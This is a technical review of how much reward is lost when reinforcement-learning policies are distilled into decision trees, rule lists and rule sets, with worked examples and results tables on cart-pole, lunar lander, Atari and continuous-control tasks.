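Lists with longer conditions can also be far more compact than trees. Converting such a list into a tree means copying the rest of the list wherever one of a rule's conditions can fail. A two-condition rule can fail at either condition, so each additional rule roughly doubles the tree. A list of ten two-condition rules on twenty unrelated features, plus a default, would become a tree with 2,047 leaves if converted this way.

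Weighted sums can shorten a list further. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, distilled a cart-pole agent into trees and counted the task as solved at an average return of 475. They needed depth 3 with tests on single features, but only depth 1 with a weighted test. As a list, the depth-1 tree is one rule and a default: push right if

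$$4.904\,(\text{position})-0.183\,(\text{velocity})+19.150\,(\text{angle})+1.520\,(\text{angular velocity})>-0.0003$$

and left otherwise. Setting the velocity's weight to zero did not reduce the return, so three features are enough.

### Lists trained by gradient descent

There is much less evidence on how much return is lost with rule lists and rule sets than with trees. Most of the figures come from two studies. Silva and colleagues trained rule lists on four tasks without a teacher, and Grandien and colleagues extracted rule sets from neural teachers on two Atari games.

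Silva and colleagues chose lists because earlier work had proposed them as especially interpretable. They trained one-sided soft trees and then hardened them. As for any leaf of a soft tree, the weight of rule i is the product of the probabilities along its path:

$$P_i=p_i\prod_{j<i}(1-p_j)$$

They tried lists of 1 to 32 rules and hardened the list with the highest soft return. The table compares these lists with their balanced trees.

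| Task | Network | Soft list | Hardened list | Rules | Hardened tree | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 414 ± 64 | 2 | 499.5 ± 0.8 | 2 |
| Lunar lander | 87.7 | 84.5 | −78 ± 32 | 16 | −88 ± 20 | 32 |
| Wildfire tracking | −86.7 | −32.3 | −39.8 ± 1.8 | 32 | −36.4 ± 2.6 | 32 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 11.3 | 0.7 ± 1.3 | 8 | 4.2 ± 1.6 | 8 |

The network was trained separately as a baseline, so its lead over a list is not a return gap in the strict sense. The hardened lists scored lower than the hardened trees on three tasks. On lunar lander, the list scored slightly higher with about half as many tests, but the difference in score is well within the spread.

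In StarCraft, the soft list had the highest return of any policy, nearly twice the network's, but hardening the list removed almost all of that return. Wildfire tracking and StarCraft allow the fairest comparison with trees, because the lists and trees were about the same size. The trees did better in both.

Hardening may damage lists more than trees because lists have longer chains of tests. Suppose three rules all prescribe "right", the default is "left", and each test gives "yes" with probability 0.4. The soft list chooses "right" with probability 0.4 + 0.24 + 0.144 = 0.784. Hardening turns every 0.4 into a "no", so the hard list always chooses "left". Balanced trees can have the same problem, but a path through a 32-leaf tree has five tests, while a list of 32 rules can have 32. Silva and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it cannot be the main reason for the loss on cart-pole,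 where the list had two rules.

The choice of list size may also have exaggerated the loss, since a list of a different size with a slightly lower soft return might have lost less return when hardened. The user study does not show that the lists were easier to read than the trees, because the reported tests compare each format only with the network.

### Rule sets extracted from Atari agents

ECLAIRE takes a trained network and uses the activations in each hidden layer to build a classifier that predicts the network's output. It then combines these classifiers into one set of rules about the original inputs. A rule can have many conditions, each comparing one input with a threshold.

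In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) applied ECLAIRE to agents called SCoBots. A SCoBot lists the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and uses those relations to choose an action. A small neural network learns the last step, and ECLAIRE distils that network.

The decision paths revealed a flaw in the Pong agent: it positioned its paddle by following the opponent's paddle. The opponent tracks the ball so closely that the vertical positions of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, the agent's score fell to the level of random play. Removing the opponent from the features and retraining fixed the problem.

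SCoBots averaged 17.2 on Pong and 97.1 on Boxing, compared with 16.4 and 90.3 for networks that played from screen images. These differences do not measure the return lost in distillation, because the published table does not separate the rule sets from the neural networks they came from, and SCoBots received different inputs from the image-based networks.

Grandien and colleagues measured the two steps separately. They trained PPO networks with one or two hidden layers, using either all the relations or a smaller selection that people had judged relevant to the game. They also compared exact object positions from the emulator with positions from a learned detector. Each cell below gives the network's return, then the rule set's. The normalised gaps use the reported random scores of −20.7 for Pong and 0.1 for Boxing.

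| Game | Relations | Hidden layers | Exact positions | Gap | Detected positions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | all | 2 | 17.4 → 4.8 | 33% | 16.8 → −7.6 | 65% |
| Pong | all | 1 | 17.0 → −15.8 | 87% | 5.4 → −3.2 | 33% |
| Pong | selected | 2 | 19.0 → 15.0 | 10% | 16.8 → 14.4 | 6% |
| Pong | selected | 1 | 14.6 → 10.6 | 11% | −1.0 → −3.8 | 14% |
| Boxing | all | 2 | 93.0 → 91.2 | 2% | 65.0 → 51.8 | 20% |
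| Boxing | all | 1 | 97.0 → 77.4 | 20% | 56.8 → 9.2 | 84% |
| Boxing | selected | 2 | 78.8 → 67.2 | 15% | 39.8 → 37.8 | 5% |
| Boxing | selected | 1 | 47.4 → 46.0 | 3% | 38.4 → 38.2 | 1% |

Every gap was 15% or less with the selected relations, but the gaps ranged from 2% to 87% with all the relations. Choosing features by hand therefore made the extraction much more reliable, but it did not always produce a better policy. In Boxing, the selection lowered the networks' own scores, so there was less return to lose when the rule sets were extracted. The best Boxing rule set used all the relations and scored 91.2 out of a possible 100.

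With all the relations, the one-layer network had the larger gap in three of four comparisons, although Grandien and colleagues had expected simpler networks to be easier to convert. These figures are rough, since each is an average over five episodes and each network comes from a single training run.

Some of the loss probably comes from the extraction data. ECLAIRE extracted its rules from 50,000 states that the network visited while taking a random action a quarter of the time. The random actions widen the range of states, but unlike DAgger, this method doesn't collect corrections for the states that the rule set's own mistakes lead to.

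These policies are also probably too complex for anyone to read. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that the rule sets are large, that their conditions are long, and that matching rules often contradict each other. They do not report the number of rules, and they did not distil the same networks into trees. Their results therefore show how much return a rule set of unknown size can lose, but not whether a tree of equal size would lose less. They used ECLAIRE's default settings and suggest tuning them to produce simpler rules.

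### Rules that describe or correct a network

*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) recorded 50 episodes of a trained agent in a Mario game and mined an ordered list of 10 rules from them, mostly about empty spaces, bricks and red coins. The list captures the agent's behaviour at a high level, but the agent did not earn high returns when it followed the rules.

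McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, also used rules to summarise a policy. Their teacher was a DQN agent in a grid world with lava, and they obtained simple, general rules from hand-designed features. They proposed using such rules to restrict the agent's unsafe actions, leaving the network in control otherwise.

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) uses rules to override or restrict a neural agent's choice of action. Positive rules prescribe an action and negative rules forbid one. If exactly one positive rule matches, the agent obeys it. If none matches, or several conflict, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value among those not forbidden, or a random action if all are forbidden. Comparing returns with and without the rules reveals weaknesses in the network.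 Because the network and the rules act together, a higher return doesn't show how well the rules would perform alone.

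## Return lost as trees shrink on cart-pole, lunar lander and Atari

### Cart-pole

Ringer and Tokic distilled a PPO teacher for the 500-step version of cart-pole into a tree with a limit of 1,024 leaves. The teacher scored 500 and the tree scored 488. They then pruned the tree in stages, and the last stage cut it from eight leaves to six while maintaining its performance. On the 200-step variant that Bastani and colleagues used, in which the cart also has to move to the right, a tree with two leaves got the full score.

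Size is therefore unlikely to be the reason when a larger cart-pole tree scores badly. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) limited VIPER's trees to 16 leaves, and the trees averaged 367 points, 133 short of the maximum. The DQN teacher networks averaged only 306, so the return gap was −61, mostly because the teachers were poor. Trees that they trained directly on reward, with the same 16-leaf limit, averaged 494.

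Small trees lose more on the swing-up version, where the pole starts hanging down and the cart has to swing it upright. VIPER's 16-leaf trees scored 444 there, compared with 599 for the DQN. Vos and Verwer say in one passage that a nearly optimal return needs 64 leaves, and in another that it needs at least 128.

### What a capped score hides

A cart-pole episode stops at 200 or 500 steps even if the policy could continue for hours. Suppose a policy drops the pole with probability q at each step, independently of the past. With a limit of T steps, its expected score is

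$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-q)^t=\frac{1-(1-q)^T}{q}$$

The table compares two such policies.

| Failure rate | Average run without a limit | Score with a 200-step limit | Score with a 500-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 198.0 | 487.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 199.8 | 498.8 |

The more reliable policy balances the pole ten times as long, but it scores only 11 points more on the 500-step version and 2 more on the 200-step version. Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 488 with a spread of 59. A policy that fails on 1 step in 10,000 would have nearly the same mean and a spread of about 63, so the tree's 12-point loss could mean that it drops the pole in one episode out of 20. A teacher with a perfect score might be far more reliable than that, or only somewhat more.

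A policy can also get a perfect score without bringing the pole to rest, because the reward only requires the pole to stay above a certain height. Bastani and colleagues distilled a second cart-pole tree without the requirement to move right, and it scored the full 200. Neither the tree nor its teacher was stable in the engineering sense, meaning that the system settles at the upright position after a small disturbance.

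They then used a different teacher, a controller from control theory with a stability guarantee near the upright position. The resulting tree had a single test, with a linear formula in each leaf, and also scored 200. They proved that, under a close approximation of the cart-pole's physics, this tree returns the system to rest from any state with all four features within 0.03 of zero.

### The depth each task needs

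Engelhardt and colleagues searched for the shallowest tree that solves each of seven control tasks. A tree solves a task if its average return over 100 episodes reaches a fixed threshold, such as 200 on lunar lander. They tried every depth from 1 to 10 and repeated each experiment ten times.

Their best method is close to DAgger. It starts with 20,000 states from the teacher's episodes. In each of ten rounds, it takes 1,000 states that the best tree so far has visited, labels them with the teacher's actions and fits new trees to all the data. The table shows the smallest tree depth that reached the threshold and the smallest that matched or exceeded the teacher's return.

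| Task | Solved, axis-aligned | Solved, oblique | Teacher's return, axis-aligned | Teacher's return, oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | over 10 | 7 | over 10 | over 10 |
| Lunar lander | over 10 | 2 | over 10 | 3 |
| Mountain car | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pendulum | 7 | 5 | 10 | 6 |

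The oblique trees needed both the weighted tests and the extra data to stay shallow. For axis-aligned trees trained only on the teacher's episodes, the depths needed to solve all seven tasks add up to 38, counting a failure at depth 10 as 10. The total falls to 35 when states the trees reached themselves are added to the training data, to 37 with oblique tests alone, and to 18 with both.

The difference is largest on lunar lander. No axis-aligned tree of depth 10 reached 200 points, even though such a tree can have 1,024 leaves. An oblique tree solved the task with three tests and four leaves, or 31 adjustable numbers. Each test uses a weighted sum of all eight features, so the tree is small but hard to interpret. Engelhardt and colleagues varied the weights and found that vertical velocity mattered most, followed by angle and horizontal velocity. Setting the weights for the two leg-contact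 sensors to zero changed little, so each test could use six features instead of eight.

These depths are rough guides, since a tree that misses the threshold by one point counts as a failure. The oblique trees also had an advantage. Their starting cuts are random, so Engelhardt and colleagues built ten at a time and kept the one with the highest return.

Qian and colleagues also found that weighted sums of features can suit lunar lander better than single-feature tests. They fitted unpruned trees and logistic regressions to recordings of the same teachers. A logistic regression separates each pair of actions with one weighted sum. With a PPO teacher, the regression kept 99% of the teacher's return and the tree kept 82%. With an A2C teacher, the regression kept 45% and the tree kept 55%.

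With a DQN teacher, the tree agreed with the network in 78% of states but earned 46% of the network's return. The regression agreed in 73% of states and earned 198%, so the student with higher fidelity again earned less. All these students learned only from the teacher's own episodes, which may explain part of the trees' losses.

### Pruning a lunar lander tree

Instead of fitting a new tree for each size, Ringer and Tokic start with a large tree and remove parts of it. Their method, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning (DACP), assumes that the branches a policy rarely uses matter least, and checks this by running the pruned policy:

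1. Run the tree and count the visits to each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes. The batch size is initially about the square root of the tree's size, rounded down to a power of two.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
4. If the return is too low, undo the removal, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
5. Where two neighbouring leaves hold the same action, merge them, which doesn't change the policy.
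6. Count the visits again and repeat. When no candidates remain, retry the nodes that failed earlier, and stop once none can go.

The lowest return that the method accepts at each step is

$$R_{\min}=\min\big(\max(R_{\text{last}}-\Delta,\ \Phi),\ R_{\text{base}}-\Delta\big)$$

where R_base is the original tree's return, R_last is the return after the last accepted step, Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step and Φ is an absolute floor. Suppose R_base is 236, Δ is 12 and Φ is 118. If the current tree scores 200, the next must score at least 188. If it scores 125, the next must score at least 118. If a lucky measurement gives 260, the requirement stays at 224 instead of rising to 248.

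The pseudocode in the paper's appendix uses a looser rule, the smaller of Φ and R_last − Δ. With the same numbers, a tree with a return of 200 could drop to 118 in one step and to 106 in the next, so the floor would not limit the total loss.

On the continuous version of lunar lander, where the policy sets two engine controls, the teacher scored 262. The table lists some of the trees from the pruning run. Its last column roughly estimates how often each tree failed to land, assuming that every failed episode scores −100 and all successful episodes share a single score. The share p of failures then satisfies p/(1 − p) = (s/(m + 100))², where m is the mean score and s is the spread.

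| Leaves | Mean return | Spread | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 | 7% |
| 769 | 230.6 | 110.2 | 10% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 | 13% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 | 24% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 157.8 | 31% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 | 32% |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 | 14% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 | 8% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 | 26% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 | 17% |

When the spread is above 100, few episodes score near the mean. The tree with 121 leaves averages 137, but it probably lands well in about two episodes out of three and crashes in the rest. Under the same assumptions, a successful landing earns about 230 to 270 points for every tree in the table, so most of the return lost to pruning comes from extra crashes and only a little from clumsier landings. For a user who cares about safety, the share of failures is more informative than the mean.

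### Why the curve dips and recovers

Extra leaves never lower the return of the best possible tree. If the measured means are accurate, some 121-leaf tree scores at least 206, because a 32-leaf tree does. The 121-leaf tree in the table scores 137, so its extraction gap is at least 69 points.

Part of this difference could be noise. A difference of 69 points would be almost four standard errors with 100 episodes per tree, but little more than one with ten. Averaging the scores of trees of similar size reduces the noise, because trees that differ by a few leaves share most of their structure. The five trees that Ringer and Tokic list between 116 and 126 leaves average 148, and the five between 29 and 33 leaves average 187. The recovery is probably real, but 187 is a fairer estimate for a tree of about 32 leaves than the single score of 206.

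The pruning method can produce such a dip. It never refits the remaining tests, so each tree depends on earlier removals. Visit counts also don't measure how much a wrong action would reduce return. A branch used only when the lander tips over gets few visits, but removing it can cause a crash. VIPER's weights measure that potential loss directly, whereas DACP relies on the return check to detect it, and a noisy check can miss it. Removing a different branch later may keep the lander out of the states where it needed the lost one.

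If we assume for illustration that a random policy scores −200, the normalised return gap is 6% with 1,024 leaves, 25% with about 120 and 16% with about 32. Ringer and Tokic compared DACP with two simpler methods. One cuts the tree at a maximum depth, and the other stops splitting groups that are already nearly uniform. DACP did better on most tasks. With all three methods, return typically changed little at first as the trees shrank, then fell sharply below a size that depended on the task.

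### When a tree beats its teacher

On the discrete version of lunar lander, Ringer and Tokic's unpruned tree scored 233, while its teacher scored 149. By the loss identity, the tree's disagreements with its teacher added 84 points per episode. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better.

The spreads were 34 for the teacher and 58 for the tree, so by the estimate above both failed in only about 2% or 3% of episodes. The teacher therefore lost its points steadily rather than through crashes, perhaps by hovering too long or wasting fuel. A tree that does not fully copy such a habit can gain points in nearly every episode. The tree may also score higher because a DAgger loop keeps the best of several trees.

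Engelhardt and colleagues found signs of needless complexity in their teacher networks for mountain car. They plotted the networks' actions over position and velocity and saw irregular patches in regions the car never visits. On the continuous version, the network scored 93.5, an oblique tree of depth 1 scored 94.2, and one of depth 2, which can copy the network more closely, scored 93.7. These differences are under one point, though, and on the discrete version the plotted trees scored −104 and −107, slightly worse than the network's −101.

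### Atari trees with object coordinates

Kohler and colleagues (2024) gave INTERPRETER's Atari trees object coordinates instead of pixels. A tool called OCAtari reads the positions of the player, enemies and other objects from the game's memory, and the tree receives each object's horizontal and vertical coordinates in the current and previous frames. A return gap on these tasks therefore doesn't reflect the difficulty of finding the objects on the screen.

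INTERPRETER fits ten trees in a DAgger-style loop, collecting 10,000 game steps for each, and keeps the best one. It adds every pairwise difference as a feature so that standard CART can test differences, such as the paddle's height minus the ball's height.

The number of pairwise differences grows with the square of the number of features. Seaquest's 172 features give 14,706 pairs. INTERPRETER first drops features that never change, such as the horizontal position of a paddle that only moves vertically. This reduces Seaquest to 54 features and 1,431 pairs. Without this step, INTERPRETER ran out of memory on the largest games.

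With 16 nodes, or about eight leaves, the trees outscored their PPO teachers on Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. The other five games were Boxing, Freeway, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis. With 64 nodes, or about 32 leaves, the trees were still readable and matched or beat the teachers on six of the eight games. Kohler and colleagues describe the other two scores as comparable, but elsewhere in the paper they report that no tree matched the teacher on Tennis, even with 64 nodes.

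When they allowed only single-feature tests, no tree came close to its teacher, even with many more nodes. A small calculation shows why. Suppose an object moves 2 pixels per frame on a screen 160 pixels wide, and the tree must decide from its current and previous positions whether it is moving left or right. One difference test settles the question. An axis-aligned tree has to divide the previous position into bands and compare the current position with the middle of each band. With n equal bands, it has 2n leaves and gets the direction right with probability

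$$\frac12+\frac{n}{80}\qquad(n\le 40)$$

A tree with eight leaves is right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, and one with 32 leaves is right 70% of the time. The tree needs 80 leaves to be right every time, and it has to repeat this structure wherever a decision depends on the direction.

The most important tests in the 16-node trees fit this explanation because each uses the difference between two coordinates. The main test was on the vertical distance between paddle and ball in Pong, the vertical distance to the object to collect in Asterix, and the vertical speed of the chicken that has to cross the road in Freeway.

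Difference tests are easy to read when they express a distance or a speed, but CART can choose any two values to subtract. One Pong program with a score of 15.5 has seven comparisons, including one that subtracts the ball's vertical position from its horizontal position. In a 32-node Seaquest program, 12 of the 14 comparisons use differences, and three of those mix horizontal and vertical positions of different objects. Such tests may help the tree choose the right action, but they have no obvious meaning in the game.

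### Losses that extra leaves do not repair

Tennis resembles Pong, but the players also move up and down the court and change ends. Kohler and colleagues distilled one 32-node tree for each end and added a test at the top to choose between them. The combined tree outscored a single 64-node tree of about the same size. The top test compares the two players' vertical positions, and the difference between those positions was already one of CART's input features. CART therefore did not find a better tree that was available at about that size, probably because it chooses splits greedily.

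In other games, the inputs lack necessary information, so adding leaves would not help. If the coordinates in Seaquest leave out the oxygen gauge, no tree can learn to surface before the air runs out. In Ms. Pac-Man, object detectors can treat the maze walls as background, which leaves the policy without the wall positions it needs to navigate.

The trees that Qian and colleagues distilled for Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner avoid this problem because their 16 inputs come from a neural image encoder. On Ms. Pac-Man, the trees almost exactly matched their PPO and DQN teachers. On Road Runner, they kept 103% and 99% of the return. The encoder remains part of the policy, so these figures measure only the loss from replacing the network's final decision step. The A2C teacher for each game took the same action in every state, which a tree with a single leaf can copy perfectly.

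A tree can also come close to its teacher's return while sharing its faults. Seaquest gives no immediate reward for picking up a diver, and INTERPRETER's tree learned from its teacher to shoot enemies and leave the divers under water. After Kohler and colleagues added one rule by hand that sends the submarine up once it has a diver, the share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

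### A benchmark of 40,000 policies

In the largest comparison, published in 2025, Kohler and colleagues distilled trained networks from a public collection into 15 kinds of student: linear policies, five sizes each of axis-aligned and oblique trees, and four sizes of small neural network. They repeated this across 16 tasks with different imitation methods and amounts of data. About 35,000 of the resulting policies were for classic control, 5,000 for simulated robots and only 400 for Atari.

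For each task, they selected the best policy of each kind and ran it for another 100 episodes, which reduces the advantage of lucky scores. They then plotted return against computing time and code size, their two proxies for readability. These plots compare different kinds of policy but don't directly show return by number of leaves. The leaf counts are also uncertain, because the trees have nominal sizes of 4 to 128 nodes but the settings list a leaf limit of twice the number of nodes. The largest trees could therefore have had anywhere from 64 to 256 leaves.

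On classic control, the students nearly always matched their teachers, and small networks tended to do best. On lunar lander, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing return, but a small network offered the best balance between simplicity and return. This agrees with the experiments of Engelhardt and colleagues, in which axis-aligned trees struggled. On Atari, the average student fell well short of its teacher, but trees did better than the other kinds of student. A tree offered the best balance on Pong, where the more complex students did not reach the 14-point threshold.

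No student solved Seaquest in the 2025 study, which required 2,000 points. That threshold was based on the lower of a DQN's score and a human's. INTERPRETER reported good Seaquest results in 2024, but it compared each tree with its own PPO teacher, and a tree can match a weak teacher while scoring below 2,000 points.

Kohler and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict how simple a good policy would be from the properties of its task. The number of state features had 81% of the total importance for predicting the time needed to compute an action, and 36% for predicting code size. This doesn't show that more features cause a larger return gap, because a linear policy or a neural network needs more arithmetic for every added feature, whatever its return. The forest could also have used the number of features to recognise the task, since there were only 16 tasks and most had a different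 number.

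## How a tree produces continuous actions

A cart-pole leaf can hold the label "left" or "right", but many tasks need a number, such as a force between −3 and 3. A regression tree supplies one. Its tests work as before, and each leaf stores the average of the teacher's actions over the training states that reach it. If the policy sets several controls at once, the leaf stores one average per control. CART picks the test that minimises the squared differences from the averages on its two branches:

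$$\sum_{s\in\text{yes}}\big(u(s)-\bar u_{\text{yes}}\big)^2+\sum_{s\in\text{no}}\big(u(s)-\bar u_{\text{no}}\big)^2$$

Here u(s) is the teacher's action in state s, and ū is the average action on that branch.

A tree with L leaves can therefore output at most L different actions, while a neural teacher can output any value in the range. Panda, Genest and colleagues (2024) point out in *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* that such a tree can't generalise even when the function it learns is a straight line. Averaging the teacher's actions within a leaf can also produce an action the teacher never takes. If the teacher pushes with a force of 3 in half of a leaf's states and −3 in the other half, the leaf outputs 0.

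### Four levels and eight levels

Suppose a teacher balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart in the direction of the lean, with a force of 15 times the angle. The angle lies between −0.2 and 0.2 radians, so the force lies between −3 and 3. If all angles are equally common in the training data, the best tree divides the range of angles into equal bands and gives each band the force at its midpoint.

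| Leaves | Width of a band | Forces | Largest error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | ±0.75, ±2.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.05 | ±0.375, ±1.125, ±1.875, ±2.625 | 0.375 | 0.22 |

For L leaves and a force range of width R, the two errors are

$$e_{\text{max}}=\frac{R}{2L},\qquad e_{\text{rms}}=\frac{R}{\sqrt{12}\,L}$$

Doubling the number of leaves halves both. Reducing the largest error to 1% of the range takes 50 leaves.

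This case is easy because the force depends on only one feature. A real balancing force also depends on the pole's angular velocity and on the cart's position and velocity. A tree with four bands for each of the four features needs up to 4⁴ = 256 leaves, and a tree with eight bands for each needs up to 8⁴ = 4,096. A tree can use fewer leaves if its bands are wide where precision matters little.

### Jumps, rapid switching and wobble

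The four-leaf tree's force jumps by 1.5 at each boundary between bands. The jump at the upright position matters most, because the force there switches from −0.75 to 0.75 and is never 0.

If we ignore momentum and assume that a force f moves the angle back towards upright by f/30 in one step, the teacher halves the angle at every step.

| Step | Teacher | Tree with 4 leaves | Tree with 8 leaves |
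|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.0725 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.0225 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.005 | −0.015 | −0.0025 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 7 | 0.001 | −0.015 | −0.0025 |

Under the teacher's control, the pole's angle and the force both fade to zero. Each tree instead swings the pole back and forth from step 4 on, and the force changes sign at every step. Control engineers call the repeating motion a limit cycle and the rapid switching chattering. With eight leaves, the swing is half as wide, but the force still switches just as often.

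A tree with an odd number of leaves can have a middle band where it applies zero force, but the pole still oscillates. An upright pole falls over by itself, so it drifts to the edge of the band, the tree pushes it back, and it drifts again.

None of this lowers a cart-pole return, but a reward that also charges for speed or effort would register it.

### The physics-aware pendulum tree

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) tested for these effects in Inverted Pendulum, the MuJoCo version of cart-pole, where the policy sets a force between −3 and 3. The reward and tilt limit are the same as in cart-pole, but an episode can last 1,000 steps. The teacher, a network trained with the TD3 algorithm, scored 1,000 in every test episode.

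To collect training data, they added random noise to the teacher's actions, which pushed the pole close to falling, and recorded how the teacher recovered. They also emphasised the first moments of each episode, when the pole is still settling. The student was a regression tree of depth 7 with one hand-made feature, which they called pole urgency:

$$\text{urgency}=\theta+K_d\,\dot\theta$$

with θ the pole's angle, θ̇ its angular velocity and K_d a fixed weight. This combination comes from the standard proportional-derivative controller, which reacts to an error and to how fast the error is changing. A test on urgency is an oblique test that a person chose in advance, and it lets the tree manage with fewer bands.

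The tree balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes, so the measured return gap was zero. However, the teacher held the pole almost still with small, smooth forces, whereas the tree switched the force rapidly from side to side, and the distribution of the pole's angle had a peak on each side of upright. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that the rapid switching could wear out real hardware, and they suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter.

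The paper defines measures for most of these effects, including the difference between the teacher's force and the tree's, the largest angle, and the rate at which the force changes sign, but it describes the switching only as high-frequency and gives no rate. It reports a wobble of about ±0.5 radians, which can't be right, because the episode would have ended at 0.21 radians. The unit may have been degrees. The paper also treats the bounded wobble as a mathematical proof of stability, although 50 simulated episodes can't prove that the pole never falls. A tree of depth 7 can have 128 leaves, twice the readable size used here. The paper doesn't compare the tree with one that lacks the urgency feature, so that feature's contribution is unknown.

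Much smaller trees can also work. In the bachelor's thesis *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees*, Cichocki (2025) used DAgger to distill a TD3 teacher on Inverted Pendulum, with the step limit raised to 10,000. A tree with 12 leaves matched the teacher's perfect score, while trees with fewer than 10 leaves did badly.

The thesis also shows that the average error in a tree's actions is a poor guide to its return. Two trees from the same DAgger run had nearly the same structure and similarly low squared errors, but one scored 10,000 and the other 597. Squared error counts every state equally, including those where a wrong force ends the episode. A good tree rarely lets the pole come close to falling, so the next round of DAgger adds few examples of those states. Cichocki found that scores recovered after such a drop because the bad tree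 reached those states and added them to the training data.

### Linear functions in the leaves

A leaf can also hold a formula. In a linear leaf, the action is a weighted sum of the state features plus a constant:

$$u(s)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_mx_m+c$$

A single linear leaf with a weight of 15 on the angle copies the example teacher exactly. If the teacher instead pushed with 30 times the angle and capped the force at ±3, three linear leaves would copy it exactly, one for the sloping part and one for each limit. When the teacher's force follows a smooth curve, halving the width of linear leaves cuts the error to about a quarter, compared with about half for constant leaves.

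A tree with a single linear leaf is a linear policy, which can be enough on an easy task. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* reports linear policies that came close to their DQN teachers on a modified inverted pendulum and on mountain car with the engine force divided into 50 levels. The 2025 benchmark by Kohler and colleagues used only trees with constant leaves, so it doesn't show how trees with linear leaves would perform.

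Linear leaves can still produce jumps, because the formulas on the two sides of a threshold need not agree there. But if one leaf covers all the states near upright, the policy there is a single linear formula, and the force shrinks smoothly to zero as the pole comes to rest. Bastani and colleagues relied on this to prove that their three-node cart-pole tree with linear leaves was stable. They searched for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at rest, positive everywhere else and always falling, and then restricted the result to states that reach that leaf.

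The main calculation took 3.9 seconds. A method that checked the state space piece by piece ran for over ten minutes and covered a region 10⁻¹⁵ times as large.

### Returns with constant and linear leaves

Panda and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by changing only the leaves. They took Dense Gradient Trees, an existing method that trains hard oblique trees by gradient descent, and replaced the constants in the leaves with linear formulas. The trees learned from reward without a teacher. The table gives the mean return and spread over five training runs, with a neural network for reference.

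| Task | Maximum leaves | Constant leaves | Linear leaves | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, continuous | 16 | 132 ± 51 | 268 ± 9 | 276 |
| Bipedal walker | 64 | 48 ± 48 | 121 ± 77 | 221 |
| Bipedal walker | 128 | 33 ± 24 | 163 ± 70 | 297 |
| Bipedal walker | 256 | 78 ± 57 | 245 ± 62 | 315 |

On lunar lander, the linear formulas removed almost all of the shortfall. On bipedal walker, trees with 64 linear leaves did better than trees with 256 constant leaves, although the spreads are wide.

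Continuous control trees allow a comparison on more tasks. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) introduced them in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, and Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended the work in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*. Each test uses one feature. Like SYMPOL, these trees learn directly from reward and use straight-through gradients to stay hard during training. The 2023 study varied how many features each leaf formula could use and distilled its largest network into constant-leaf trees with DAgger. Leaf counts are in brackets.

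| Task | Distilled, constant | Constant | 1 feature | 2 features | All features | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 777 (32) | 984 (32) | 1,000 (8) | 1,000 (4) | 1,000 (2) | 1,000 |
| Lunar lander, continuous | 185 (32) | 192 (32) | 190 (8) | 258 (8) | 301 (8) | 299 |
| Lane keeping | 395 (16) | 374 (16) | 438 (16) | 459 (16) | 477 (16) | 478 |
| Single-lane ring road | 122 (16) | 121 (16) | 122 (16) | 122 (16) | 121 (16) | 122 |
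| Multi-lane ring road | 1,249 (31) | 1,272 (16) | 1,270 (16) | 1,280 (16) | 1,249 (16) | 1,012 |
| Figure-eight road | 1,114 (16) | 1,004 (16) | 1,072 (16) | 1,089 (16) | 994 (16) | 1,104 |

Linear leaves helped on the first three tasks, where the policy has to balance, land or steer precisely. On lunar lander, a tree with eight full linear leaves matched the network's return, while one with 32 constant leaves fell more than 100 points short. In Ringer and Tokic's tests, pruned trees with about 32 leaves earned nearly the same return.

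On the three traffic tasks, where one car tries to smooth the flow of the others, the type of leaf made little consistent difference. The distilled tree with constant leaves had the highest score on the figure-eight road. The original paper reports that the trees beat networks by up to 33%, apparently by comparing the best multi-lane result with the average of three networks. The best of those networks scored 1,240, 3% less than the best tree.

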